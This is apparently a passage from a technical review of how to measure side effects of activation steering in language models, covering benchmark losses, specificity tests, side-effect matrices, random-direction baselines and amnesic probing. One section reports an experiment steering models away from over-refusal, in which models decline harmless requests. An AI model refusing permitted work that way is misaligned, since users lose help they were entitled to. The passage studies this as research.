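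The flexible program can also make mistakes. A model steered to be friendlier might give the correct answer, 12, and then wish the reader luck with the other 3 problems, and the program would record 3 as the answer. Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness, because an edit that makes the model choose the letter A more often lowers the score even if the model has lost no knowledge. Shuffling the options and running the test again would reveal this bias.

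It helps to report unreadable answers separately. If a steered model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and gives no readable answer to the other 20, its accuracy is 60%, but it was right on 75% of the questions it answered. Both figures matter, because unreadable answers are also a loss to the user. An accuracy well below 25% on four-option questions is a warning sign, because a model that had lost all its knowledge but still picked a letter would score about 25%.

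### A loss of 3 points and a loss of 16

The Llama-3.3-70B study shows how much the design of an edit can matter when the model and target concept stay the same. Besides honesty, the researchers tried to restore compassion in a model whose system prompt told it to be dismissive. They then ran MMLU with steering applied to every token.

All three methods push hidden states along a direction $v$ of length 1. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The other two first compute the token's position along the direction, $\rho = h \cdot v$, and leave the token alone unless $\rho$ is below a boundary $m$. The boundary comes from a linear classifier that separates honest responses from dishonest ones. For tokens below it, "steer to target" moves the hidden state to a fixed position $s$, and "steer to mirror" reflects it across the boundary, with a multiplier $\alpha$:

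$$\text{target: } h' = h + (s - \rho)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{mirror: } h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,v$$

The table shows each method at its chosen strength. The honesty and compassion scores, out of 100, are for the model under the malicious prompts. Without those prompts, it scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty edit | Compassion | MMLU with compassion edit |
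|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

The mirror method stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered MMLU score for both traits. The target method lost 4 points with the compassion edit but 16 with the honesty edit, more than uniform steering did. According to the study, the honesty loss is large because ordinary text in this model, such as an MMLU question, falls near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method "corrects" tokens that have nothing to do with lying.

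The formulas show why the mirror method is so much gentler with those tokens. Take a boundary at 0, a target at 10 and a mirror multiplier of 4. A clearly dishonest token at −2 moves 12 units under the target method and 16 under the mirror method, so both treat it as a serious case. A neutral token at −0.1 moves 10.1 units under the target method but only 0.8 under the mirror method. In the experiment, the honesty target was also extremely far away, at 36 standard deviations above the average for honest responses. (The researchers calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole responses, which vary much less than single tokens do.)

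Results on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, support this explanation. The target method's honesty edit lowered MMLU by only about 0.6 points. But it also raised honesty less on this model, from 31 to 66, so the smaller loss may partly reflect a weaker edit. A more direct test would be to move the boundary in Llama and see whether the loss shrinks as fewer neutral tokens fall below it.

The mirror method had good MMLU scores, but it restored less honesty and less compassion than either of the other methods, so the comparison is partly between a stronger edit and a weaker one. The tradeoff looks favourable for compassion, where the mirror method restored 4 points less than the target method and scored nearly 4 points higher on MMLU. For honesty, it restored 15 points less and scored 13 points higher on MMLU.

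Fluency checks did not detect these losses. The researchers had chosen each method's layer and strength to keep a coherence score at 90% or more of its normal level, and the target method's honesty edit passed that check but lost 16 points on MMLU. The gap between coherence and performance was even wider in a third experiment, on toxicity. Uniform steering at strength 3 produced responses that scored 90.5 for coherence, close to the normal 93.5. At the same strength, the steered model won only 6% of the time on AlpacaEval, where a grader compares its replies to everyday requests with the unsteered model's and 50% would mean no loss. The two measurements come from different prompts and from layers three apart, but steering can clearly make a model's replies much less useful while they remain grammatical.

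### Large losses under one method, small ones under another

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Goodfire's Auto Steer tool. The user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds the sparse autoencoder features that differ between them, and sets new values for those features. The researchers used the tool to steer two Llama models towards 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or authoritative, while the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, with written reasoning. They compared this with asking for the behaviour in the prompt, and with doing both. GPT-4o-mini scored each response out of 5 for how well it showed the behaviour and out of 5 for coherence.

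| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
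| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 18 points compared with no request, and the larger model's by about 12. Guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, so the smaller model's drop from 64% to 46% removed nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

Accuracy varied much more between behaviours than the averages show. In the smaller model, steering towards being concise, diplomatic or persuasive left accuracy at 61%. Steering towards humour reduced it to 32%, and steering towards being "educational and accessible" reduced it to 25%, the level expected from guessing. In the larger model, steering towards being motivational reduced accuracy to 36%. The behaviours that lowered accuracy least were mostly ones that answers to exam questions already show, so the edit had little to change.

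Sprejer and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the edit rather than to the jokes and pep talks it produces, because prompting for the same behaviours did not lower accuracy. The larger model is weak evidence for this, because prompting raised its behaviour score by only 0.02, and a request with almost no effect can't be expected to do harm. The smaller model gives better evidence, because combining the prompt with Auto Steer produced more of the behaviour than Auto Steer alone and still left accuracy nearly 7 points higher. If the behaviour itself caused the errors, the combination should have lowered accuracy further.

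Some of the loss comes from formatting. The researchers marked a response wrong if it lacked the tag that should introduce the final answer, and these responses were often incoherent. They also found that more coherent responses were more often correct, with a correlation of 0.30 across individual responses, and they take this as a sign that steering disrupts the reasoning and not only the wording. But the marking rule would produce part of that correlation even if the model had worked out the right answer, because a garbled response that omits the tag gets both a low coherence score and an automatic wrong mark.

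Vu and Nguyen found much smaller losses when they steered models towards or away from refusing requests. Their method rotates the hidden state instead of adding a vector to it. If $p$ is the part of the hidden state that lies in a chosen plane containing the refusal direction, the edit is

$$h' = h - p + \|p\|\,u_\theta$$

where $u_\theta$ is a vector of length 1 in that plane, pointing at angle $\theta$. The edit turns $p$ to the new angle without changing its length. They ran shortened versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at every tenth degree of a full circle. Scores mostly stayed near those of the unsteered model and in many cases rose above them, although with only 100 questions per benchmark, gains of a few points could be chance. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which did worse on every benchmark between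 160° and 280°.

These results come from a version of the method that rotates a hidden state only if it already leans towards refusal. In the data that Vu and Nguyen used to find the direction, harmful requests leaned towards refusal and harmless ones leaned away. Benchmark questions are harmless, so the edit presumably left many of their hidden states unchanged. That helps someone deploying the model, but it makes the steady scores weak evidence about how the rotation affects the hidden states it does change. When they rotated every hidden state instead, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, though the larger models stayed coherent.

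This could explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The mirror method and the selective rotation both leave most unrelated text alone, and both kept benchmark scores nearly level. Uniform steering in Llama-3.3-70B changed every token and lowered scores by 7 to 13 points. In an earlier study, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, steering refusal lowered scores across several benchmarks, even on safe questions with no apparent link to refusal. Vu and Nguyen also steered refusal, so the choice of concept can't account for the difference.

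Edit strength probably matters as well. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the strength that the tool's maker recommends, and they acknowledge that a weaker setting might keep accuracy while still changing behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work by Soo and colleagues that found this pattern with another feature-based method. Low strengths changed behaviour and preserved capabilities, but capabilities declined more and more as strength increased. One score at one strength is therefore little evidence about a method. Evaluators need to plot accuracy against efficacy over a range of strengths, so they can compare methods at the same level of the intended effect.

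### Losses that papers leave out

Published papers probably make steering look safer than it is. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a November 2024 Alignment Forum post, criticized many steering papers for either not checking for losses in general performance or measuring them in ways that made them look small. Its writers had consistently found such losses in their own work, and the losses were often large. The post also cited Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who found that steering lowered the quality of answers to complex questions, in some cases by as much as halving the computing power used to train the model would.

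The post recommended running small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring perplexity on high-quality text. Vu and Nguyen's shortened benchmarks follow the first suggestion, and the Llama-3.3-70B study used three full ones. According to that study, however, Siu and colleagues' 2025 safety evaluation of steering covered 17 datasets but never checked whether the steered text was coherent.

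## Do steady benchmark scores show that an edit is specific?

Many researchers conclude that an edit changed nothing else if the steered model still writes fluently and does well on exam questions. Goyal and Daumé compared how twelve earlier steering studies tested specificity. Eight measured fluency or benchmark accuracy. Only two examined behaviours close to the target, one of them partially, and none examined whether those behaviours persist on misleading or hostile inputs.

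There is a reasonable case for relying on general tests such as MMLU, because an edit that corrupts hidden states widely should lower the score on at least some of its many subjects. The tests are also the same for every edit, so nobody can pick the questions that make a method look good. Critics answer that damage is concentrated in behaviours close to the target, which exam questions don't test. For example, a model that steering has made too eager to agree with its user can still solve an equation. Both sides accept that a falling score is evidence of a side effect, but they disagree about what a steady score proves.

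### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three kinds. An edit has *general specificity* if the model stays fluent and does as well as before on unrelated tasks. It has *control specificity* if behaviours closely related to the target stay the same on ordinary inputs. It has *robust specificity* if those related behaviours also stay the same when the inputs are misleading or adversarial.

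Goyal and Daumé's faithfulness experiment shows how the three can differ. Chatbots often receive a document along with a question, and sometimes they ignore the document and answer from memory. Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow the document instead. They used a dataset that pairs each question with an altered passage contradicting what the model learned in training, and they wrote distractor passages themselves. One of the questions is "Who won the NCAA basketball championship in 1994?"

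| Passage supplied | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Duke won in 1994 (altered) | Duke | Efficacy |
| None | Arkansas | Control specificity |
| Kentucky won in 1996 (distractor) | Arkansas | Robust specificity |

The distractor is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question, so a careful reader would ignore it.

They tried five ways of finding a direction. The first two, the difference of average activations and a probe's weight vector, appeared in earlier sections. The third, a "supervised steering vector", is trained to make the desired answers more likely, and the fourth, ReFT-r1, combines that training with a probe. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, is the method mentioned earlier that uses a separate control direction. For the first four methods, the training examples also included questions without a passage, paired with the original answers, to reduce the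 risk that the edit would damage the model's memory.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. All the figures are percentages except perplexity, which the researchers measured on replies to everyday requests.

| Edit | Altered passage | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity | No passage | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 55 | 45 | 3.8 | 49 | 46 |
| Difference of averages | 52 | 62 | 45 | 3.3 | 48 | 25 |
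| Probe's weight vector | 52 | 56 | 45 | 3.9 | 48 | 21 |
| Supervised steering vector | 57 | 28 | 28 | 7.6 | 52 | 21 |
| ReFT-r1 | 57 | 53 | 48 | 4.1 | 43 | 21 |
| Partial orthogonalization | 55 | 52 | 47 | 4.4 | 46 | 24 |

The difference of averages gives good results in every column but the last. The steered model follows altered passages more often, scores higher on MMLU, writes as fluently as before and still answers from memory when there is no passage. But a distractor now lowers its score by 23 points compared with no passage, while the unsteered model's score fell by only 3.

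The supervised steering vector clearly did general damage, cutting MMLU accuracy to roughly chance and doubling perplexity. Yet it lowered accuracy with distractors by 25 points, the same amount as the probe's weight vector and ReFT-r1, which barely changed the benchmark scores.

The same holds across all 20 combinations of method and model. The other models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. In 12 combinations, MMLU accuracy rose or fell by no more than 2 points, while accuracy with distractors fell by an average of 18 points. In the 8 where MMLU accuracy fell further, accuracy with distractors also fell by an average of 18 points. For these edits, a steady MMLU score did not indicate a smaller loss of accuracy with distractors. The three smaller models had less accuracy to lose, starting at 14% to 25% with distractors, and every edit reduced it to between 1% and 8%.

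General tests can also give conflicting results. ReFT-r1 raised Qwen's MMLU score by a point but also raised its perplexity from 3.8 to 14.8, so an evaluator who ran only MMLU would have missed a large loss of fluency.

The distractor test counts every reply except the original answer as wrong, so it can't distinguish a model that answers "Kentucky" from one that replies that the passage doesn't give the answer. The second reply is still a side effect, since the unsteered model would have answered "Arkansas", but it is much less harmful, and arguably the model is just taking faithfulness to the document too literally.

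### Over-refusal

Goyal and Daumé's other experiment concerned over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. They steered the same four models to answer more of these harmless requests and checked whether the models stayed safe. Averaged over the 20 combinations, MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and safety on ordinary harmful requests by 1 point. Safety under adversarial prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards, fell by about 16 points on average and decreased in every combination.

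MMLU scores were again misleading, because the edit that lowered them by far the most lowered adversarial safety the least. That edit took accuracy from 62% to 33%, which Goyal and Daumé describe as a 47% drop. The percentages in their text, including those for safety, are relative to the unsteered score, so reading them as percentage points would overstate the damage.

The change on ordinary harmful requests is small partly because of how the edits were selected. The researchers chose the strength of each edit on validation data by balancing answers to harmless requests against answers to harmful ones, so settings that made the model unsafe on ordinary requests tended to be rejected. They did not use adversarial prompts to make this choice. A score that helped to select an edit is weak evidence that the edit is specific, for much the same reason that the probe used to make an edit can't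 also be used to judge it.

Goyal and Daumé ran the over-refusal experiment with and without examples of the related behaviour in the training data, and adversarial safety fell by similar amounts in both cases. They consider tuning on adversarial prompts as a remedy but warn that it may not protect against new kinds of attack.

### Measuring 67 behaviours under every edit

Goyal and Daumé tested related behaviours that they already had reason to worry about. Beyond those, they ran only the general tests, so their results can't show whether side effects are worse for behaviours related to the target than for others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* covers many more behaviours, 67 in all, including concision, empathy and refusal strictness. The researchers computed a steering direction for each behaviour from contrasting prompts and kept a direction only if it changed its own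 behaviour as intended. This left 47 to 52 usable directions in each of three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

They then steered along each direction at five strengths while the model responded to 96 prompts, from vague requests to borderline-harmful ones, four times each. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of behaviour $j$ as the strength of edit $i$ increased. The effect of the edit is the average slope over the prompts, $\bar\beta_{ij}$, multiplied by the width $w_i$ of the range of strengths:

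$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i\,\bar\beta_{ij}$$

A value of 0.25 means the rating rises by a quarter of a point from one end of the range to the other. These values form a matrix with a row for each edited behaviour and a column for each behaviour the judge rated.

For each direction, the researchers used the widest range in which every sampled response stayed fluent, meaning that its perplexity was at most 20% above normal and it didn't repeat itself too much. (Three directions on Gemma-3-4B turned out to exceed this limit.) So nearly all the side effects in the matrix occurred in text that had passed a fluency check.

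After a correction for testing thousands of pairs at once, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, which comes to 22 to 33 side effects per edit. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

Steering along random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control covered only six cells and one random seed. The comparison also slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the median leaves out effects too weak to be significant. But the weakest effect the study could reliably detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, which is still more than ten times the random figure.

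A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It ranges from short, minimal answers to answers in which models take more initiative, explain more and give more examples. The rating scheme could have produced this pattern if the judge rated several of these behaviours similarly whatever the text, so the researchers also had the judge rate text from the unsteered models. The leading pattern there accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance, so most of the shared change in the ratings came from steering.

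### Side effects don't follow similarity

Similarity between steering directions explains less than a quarter of the side effects, which suggests that they don't gather close to the target. Part of the reason is that any measure of similarity gives one value for a pair of behaviours, whereas the effect of steering A on B often differs from the effect of steering B on A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

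The size of an effect depended much more on which behaviour the judge was rating than on which one the researchers had steered. The rated behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours therefore seem to change under almost any edit. In Gemma-3-4B, six of the nine strongest effects were on initiative or giving examples. The critics are right that side effects are concentrated in behaviours that exam questions don't test, but closeness to the target, at least when measured by similarity of directions, is a poor predictor of which behaviours will change.

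If evaluators could forecast which behaviours an edit will move, they would know what to test. The study's forecasting method needs only text from the unsteered model. It fits a linear map $W$ that predicts the hidden state a few layers later from the hidden state at the edited layer, and trains a probe $r_j$ at the later layer for each behaviour. The forecast for edit $v_i$ is then

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

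This method carries the steering direction forward through the network and measures how far the result points along the probe. Unlike a similarity score, it can give opposite results for the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A.

The researchers tested the method on edits whose effects they had held back, and on the 37 to 46 behaviours that probes could read reliably. The average rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain similarity. Noise in the measurements would have limited even a perfect forecast to between 0.83 and 0.91. For the strongest tenth of its predictions, the method got the direction of the change right 68% to 78% of the time. Plain similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own strongest predictions, and this difference was not statistically significant. Always guessing the more common direction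 would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

The forecasts were worse at finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviours that the method predicted an edit would move most, only 25% to 34% were among the strongest tenth of effects. Ranking behaviours by how much they had moved under other edits did better, at 42% to 54%, but someone has to measure the effects of those edits first. Doing this once could be worthwhile for a model that people steer often, because evaluators could then check the most easily moved behaviours after every new edit, as well as the ones they suspect.

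### Steady reasoning, shifting social and moral answers

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning directly with other behaviours under the same edits. This is the conference version of the 17-dataset safety evaluation mentioned in the previous section, expanded to 18 datasets. They tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each time, they steered a model towards one goal, either refusing less, making fewer unsupported or contradictory claims, or showing less demographic bias, and then measured the other behaviours.

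They summarize side effects as *entanglement*, the root mean square of the changes in the non-target scores:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_d\,\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out, and it gives large changes extra weight. With four datasets, an entanglement of 5 points could mean that every score moved by 5 points, or that one moved by 10 and the others didn't move at all. Improvements count as much as losses.

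Their standard procedure discarded any edit that changed the model's predictions on everyday instructions by an average KL divergence above 0.1, measured at the last token of the prompt. Among the remaining edits, entanglement on reasoning questions stayed below 2% in every case. On social behaviours, such as flattering the user or claiming human traits, and on moral and political questions, it exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models. Anyone who judged these edits only by reasoning scores would have concluded that they had almost no side effects.

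Some of the changes would have been very hard to guess. One edit, for reducing contradictions of a supplied document, has nearly the same target as Goyal and Daumé's faithfulness edit. It moved Gemma's answers to political questions to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the hallucination edits, the paper puts the largest political shifts at 28% to the left and 25% to the right. (The abstract of *SteeringSafety* on the conference website gives 19% and 21%, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

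The contrast is more likely to come from how strongly the model prefers its answers than from the format of the tests. The main reasoning datasets are multiple-choice, and a model that strongly prefers the right answer will keep choosing it after a modest push. On many moral and political questions, the model may have no strong preference, so a small shift would be enough to change its answer. Format may still explain part of the contrast, because the social behaviours come from free-form replies, where a small change in tone can alter the rating. It is unlikely to be the main reason, since the moral and political questions also ask the model to pick a side and those answers moved a lot.

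The results also provide good evidence that general checks are useful. When Siu and colleagues dropped the KL limit, entanglement from the refusal and hallucination edits often more than doubled. The limit evidently removed many of the worst edits, but passing it doesn't show that an edit is specific.

They also tried conditional steering, which usually caused less entanglement than unlimited steering at similar efficacy. It worked badly for bias because the prompts in the bias tests were too similar to everyday instructions for the condition to separate them. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the conditional edit meant to stop the model from contradicting a document made it less safe and far more biased.

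### When steering suppresses the wrong outputs

An overall score can also be misleading about the target behaviour. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned language models to reduce social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and aggregate metrics hid this difference.

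Suppose a model gives a stereotypical answer on 40% of prompts, an unbiased one on 40% and an irrelevant one on 20%, and an evaluator counts only the unbiased answers. One edit changes the answer from stereotypical to unbiased on 15% of prompts. Another changes it from irrelevant to unbiased on 15% of prompts and leaves the stereotypical answers alone. Both raise the score from 40% to 55%, but only the first reduces stereotyping. The evaluator has to report all three shares to tell the edits apart.

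Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning squeezes hidden states into fewer directions, which would make unrelated behaviours harder to separate. If they are right, results from pretrained models will make steering look more precise than it is in the chatbots people use, nearly all of which are fine-tuned.

### Small models, model judges and changes of style

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Goyal and Daumé went up to 8 billion parameters, and the 67-behaviour study went up to 12 billion. Larger models might keep their concepts further apart, but so far nothing suggests that side effects shrink with size. In the Gemma family, the 12-billion-parameter model had significant effects in about half of the pairs and the 4-billion-parameter model in a third, though this comparison is rough because the two models tolerated different ranges of steering strength. Siu and colleagues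 also ran smaller versions of Qwen, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and found that social behaviours were the most sensitive to refusal steering at every size. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* reports that changing one behaviour altered others, again asymmetrically, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Goyal and Daumé note that steering requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't run these tests on closed commercial models.

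A more serious objection is that the 67-behaviour matrices rest on the ratings of one language model. A second model from another family agreed closely with it (a rank correlation of 0.93 on the responses that both rated), but two models can share the same mistakes. One of the researchers also rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from drafts that a language model had written. Agreement with the judge reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four of the 15 behaviours. The individual entries in the matrices therefore deserve less trust than the overall finding that side effects are common.

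The judge models can't explain the faithfulness result, however, because Goyal and Daumé scored those answers by exact match with the correct text. Siu and colleagues likewise recorded which side the model picked on their moral and political questions.

However, many side effects may be harmless changes of style. A model that gives more examples, for instance, has not become worse. The main pattern in the 67-behaviour matrix is a change of this kind, in how terse or expansive the answers are. After the researchers subtracted that pattern, the median size of the remaining effects was 0.08 to 0.14 points, close to the smallest they could detect. By this measure, the typical side effect is that answers become somewhat wordier or terser, with a further change that few users would notice.

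However, in 43% to 50% of the significant effects, most of the change came from something other than this pattern. For four core safety behaviours, the pattern accounted for only about 40% of the effect in the two Gemma models, compared with about 70% over all behaviours, so style explains less of the change in the behaviours where a change would matter most. Style also doesn't explain why a model that could correctly name the 1994 winner stops giving the right answer when someone mentions 1996.

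As with harmless shifts in KL, whether longer answers matter depends on the purpose of the edit. They may not bother someone deploying a chatbot, but they are a problem for an experimenter.

### An experiment that could settle it

For the small, instruction-tuned models in these studies, steady scores are not always adequate evidence that an edit is specific. Steady scores on a good set of general tests may still make serious side effects unlikely for most edits, even if they can't rule them out. Goyal and Daumé's faithfulness results are evidence against this weaker claim too, but they cover only 20 edits with one target.

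To test the weaker claim, researchers would have to measure general scores and a wide set of other behaviours on the same edited models. They could make several hundred edits with different targets, methods and strengths, and add random-direction controls of the same size. They would list the non-target behaviours in advance, including neighbours of the target and behaviours that tend to change under any edit. They would then check how much these behaviours changed under the edits that kept fluency and benchmark accuracy steady. If the changes were hardly larger than those from random directions, in large models as well as small ones, general tests would be enough for most purposes. If the changes were as large as those from edits that lowered the scores, general tests would be useful only for catching broken models.

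The inputs would have to resemble real use. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* asked for this in 2024, and *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* also asked for long conversations, tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and a deliberate search for cases where steering fails. Researchers would have to keep the misleading and adversarial inputs out of the data they use to choose the edit strength. For behaviours that depend on judgement, people would have to rate enough responses to show which changes they notice and which of those they mind.

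## What should the edited model be compared with?

The size of a side effect depends on what the edited model is compared with. In tests by Sprejer and colleagues, switching on Auto Steer lowered Llama 8B's MMLU score by about 18 points compared with the unedited model given no request for the behaviour. Using Auto Steer instead of a prompt that asked for the behaviour lowered the score by about 20 points.

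Evaluators have six baselines to choose from, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The unedited model on the same inputs | The total change |
| An edit of the same size or rank in a random direction | How much change comes from disturbing the hidden state at all |
| A direction computed in the same way from shuffled concept labels | Whether the concept mattered to the direction found |
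| A sparse autoencoder's output with no feature changed | How much change comes from imperfect reconstruction |
| A real input that differs only in the concept | Which changes are proper consequences of the concept |
| A prompt or fine-tuning that produces the same behaviour | Whether the edit is worth its side effects |

The unedited model is the natural starting point, and most of the tests in earlier sections used it. But comparing with it alone doesn't show what caused a change. A 5-point fall in accuracy could come from changing the target concept, from changing a correlated concept that shares its direction, or from pushing the hidden state to values it doesn't normally take. The other baselines help to separate these causes.

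### Random directions

Any large enough change to a hidden state can damage a model's outputs. To estimate that damage, an evaluator makes edits of the same size in random directions. If the concept edit lowers accuracy by 5 points and the random edits lower it by 4, most of the loss probably has little to do with the concept.

A single random direction can be a misleading control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards and away from a category labelled "social", and included one random direction as a control. At a strength of 16, the random direction lowered the category's score by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that control, steering towards the category raised the score by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes are about +17 and −24, so the choice of baseline reverses which edit looks stronger. The random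 control is the better baseline if almost any push lowers this score. But this particular direction may have happened to point away from the category, in which case subtracting its effect distorts both figures, and testing one random direction can't show which explanation is right. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors, and one of its main standardized effects varied only between 4.84 and 5.06 depending on the vector.

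Averaging over many random directions can also hide their effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared 109 steering edits on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with 20 random directions each. The real edits moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the random ones averaged close to zero. But random directions push one way about as often as the other, so their mean would be near zero even if each had a large effect. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) also reported the spread of the random directions' effects. Steering Qwen3-14B away from flattering its user changed the paper's behaviour score by 4.23. None of 320 random directions changed it as much, but the top 5% changed it by at least 2.35, more than half the real effect. For side effects, where a change in either direction counts, the evaluator should average the absolute changes.

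"The same size" can also mean two things. The usual choice is the same length in activation space. But the output probabilities are far more sensitive to some directions than to others, and Luo and colleagues therefore match random edits by KL divergence on unrelated prompts. For a small edit of strength $c$ along a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

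where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and $v^\top F v$ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement along $v$. Suppose this sensitivity is 4 for the steering direction and 0.16 for a random one. At a strength of 0.2, steering produces a KL of 0.08 nats and the random edit only 0.0032. The random edit has to be five times as long to disturb the output equally.

Matching a random edit to the steering edit by length shows the evaluator how much disturbance an edit of that length causes in a typical direction. Matching them by KL makes the total disturbance on the matching prompts equal, so the evaluator can compare which behaviors each edit changes. If both edits produce a KL of 0.1 nats but only steering makes the model less safe, general disturbance doesn't explain the loss of safety.

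### How controls changed the conclusions of amnesic probing

Erasure edits need the same control, matched on the number of removed directions instead of length. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's last hidden layer and test whether BERT uses them to predict words. In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any edit.

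"Amnesic Probing" used two controls to test edits that remove a property from a model's hidden states. The first removed the same number of random directions instead. The second, called a selectivity control, restored the property by attaching 32 numbers encoding its correct label to each edited hidden state and retraining the part of the network that follows. If the edit removed only that property, accuracy should recover.

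The table shows word-prediction accuracy. "Grammatical role" means labels such as subject and object.

| Property | Directions removed | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
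| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

Removing grammatical role lowers BERT's accuracy by 87 points, which makes it look like the most important property if the edited model is compared only with the unedited one. But removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden state lowers accuracy by 82 points. The gap between the real and random edits is 5 points for grammatical role, 44 for the finer parts of speech, 28 for the coarser ones and 9 for named entities. Of these four properties, the only ones whose removal did any harm, grammatical role therefore has the largest total effect but the smallest effect beyond random damage. This doesn't prove that BERT makes little use of grammatical role, because accuracy after the random edit was already so low that the real edit could not lower it much further. Elazar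 and colleagues decline to rank the properties, because INLP removed a different share of the hidden state for each.

Giving the property back through labels and retraining supports the same conclusion. Accuracy recovered to only 74% for grammatical role, so the edit had also removed information that the labels couldn't replace. The target for recovery should be higher than the original 94%, because the labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without an edit. The 92.7% for the finer parts of speech therefore still leaves about 5 points of unexplained damage. Even full recovery wouldn't prove that the edit removed only the intended property, since the network might use the labels to compensate for losing something else.

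Elazar and colleagues then hid each word from BERT, as in BERT's training. Removing grammatical role lowered accuracy from 57% to 4.67%, and so did removing random directions. Both edits had removed 820 directions, more than the space's 768 dimensions, so nothing was left. Without the random control, the drop would have looked like overwhelming evidence that BERT depends on grammatical role.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the first experiment with erasure methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection takes one direction per class, from the average of the other classes to the average of that class, and LEACE is the one-step method described earlier. The results for grammatical role were:

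| Method | Directions | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |

With INLP, the random edit did more damage than the real one, and the same happened for the finer parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP gives no evidence that BERT uses these properties. But a flaw in the control may partly explain this result. The control's accuracy of 4.67% is the figure from the experiment in which nothing was left, while INLP, with the same nominal number of directions, left enough to reach 8.7%. INLP's directions probably overlapped, so it removed fewer dimensions than the control. Evaluators should match the control to the number of dimensions an edit actually removes, which can be smaller than its nominal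 number of directions.

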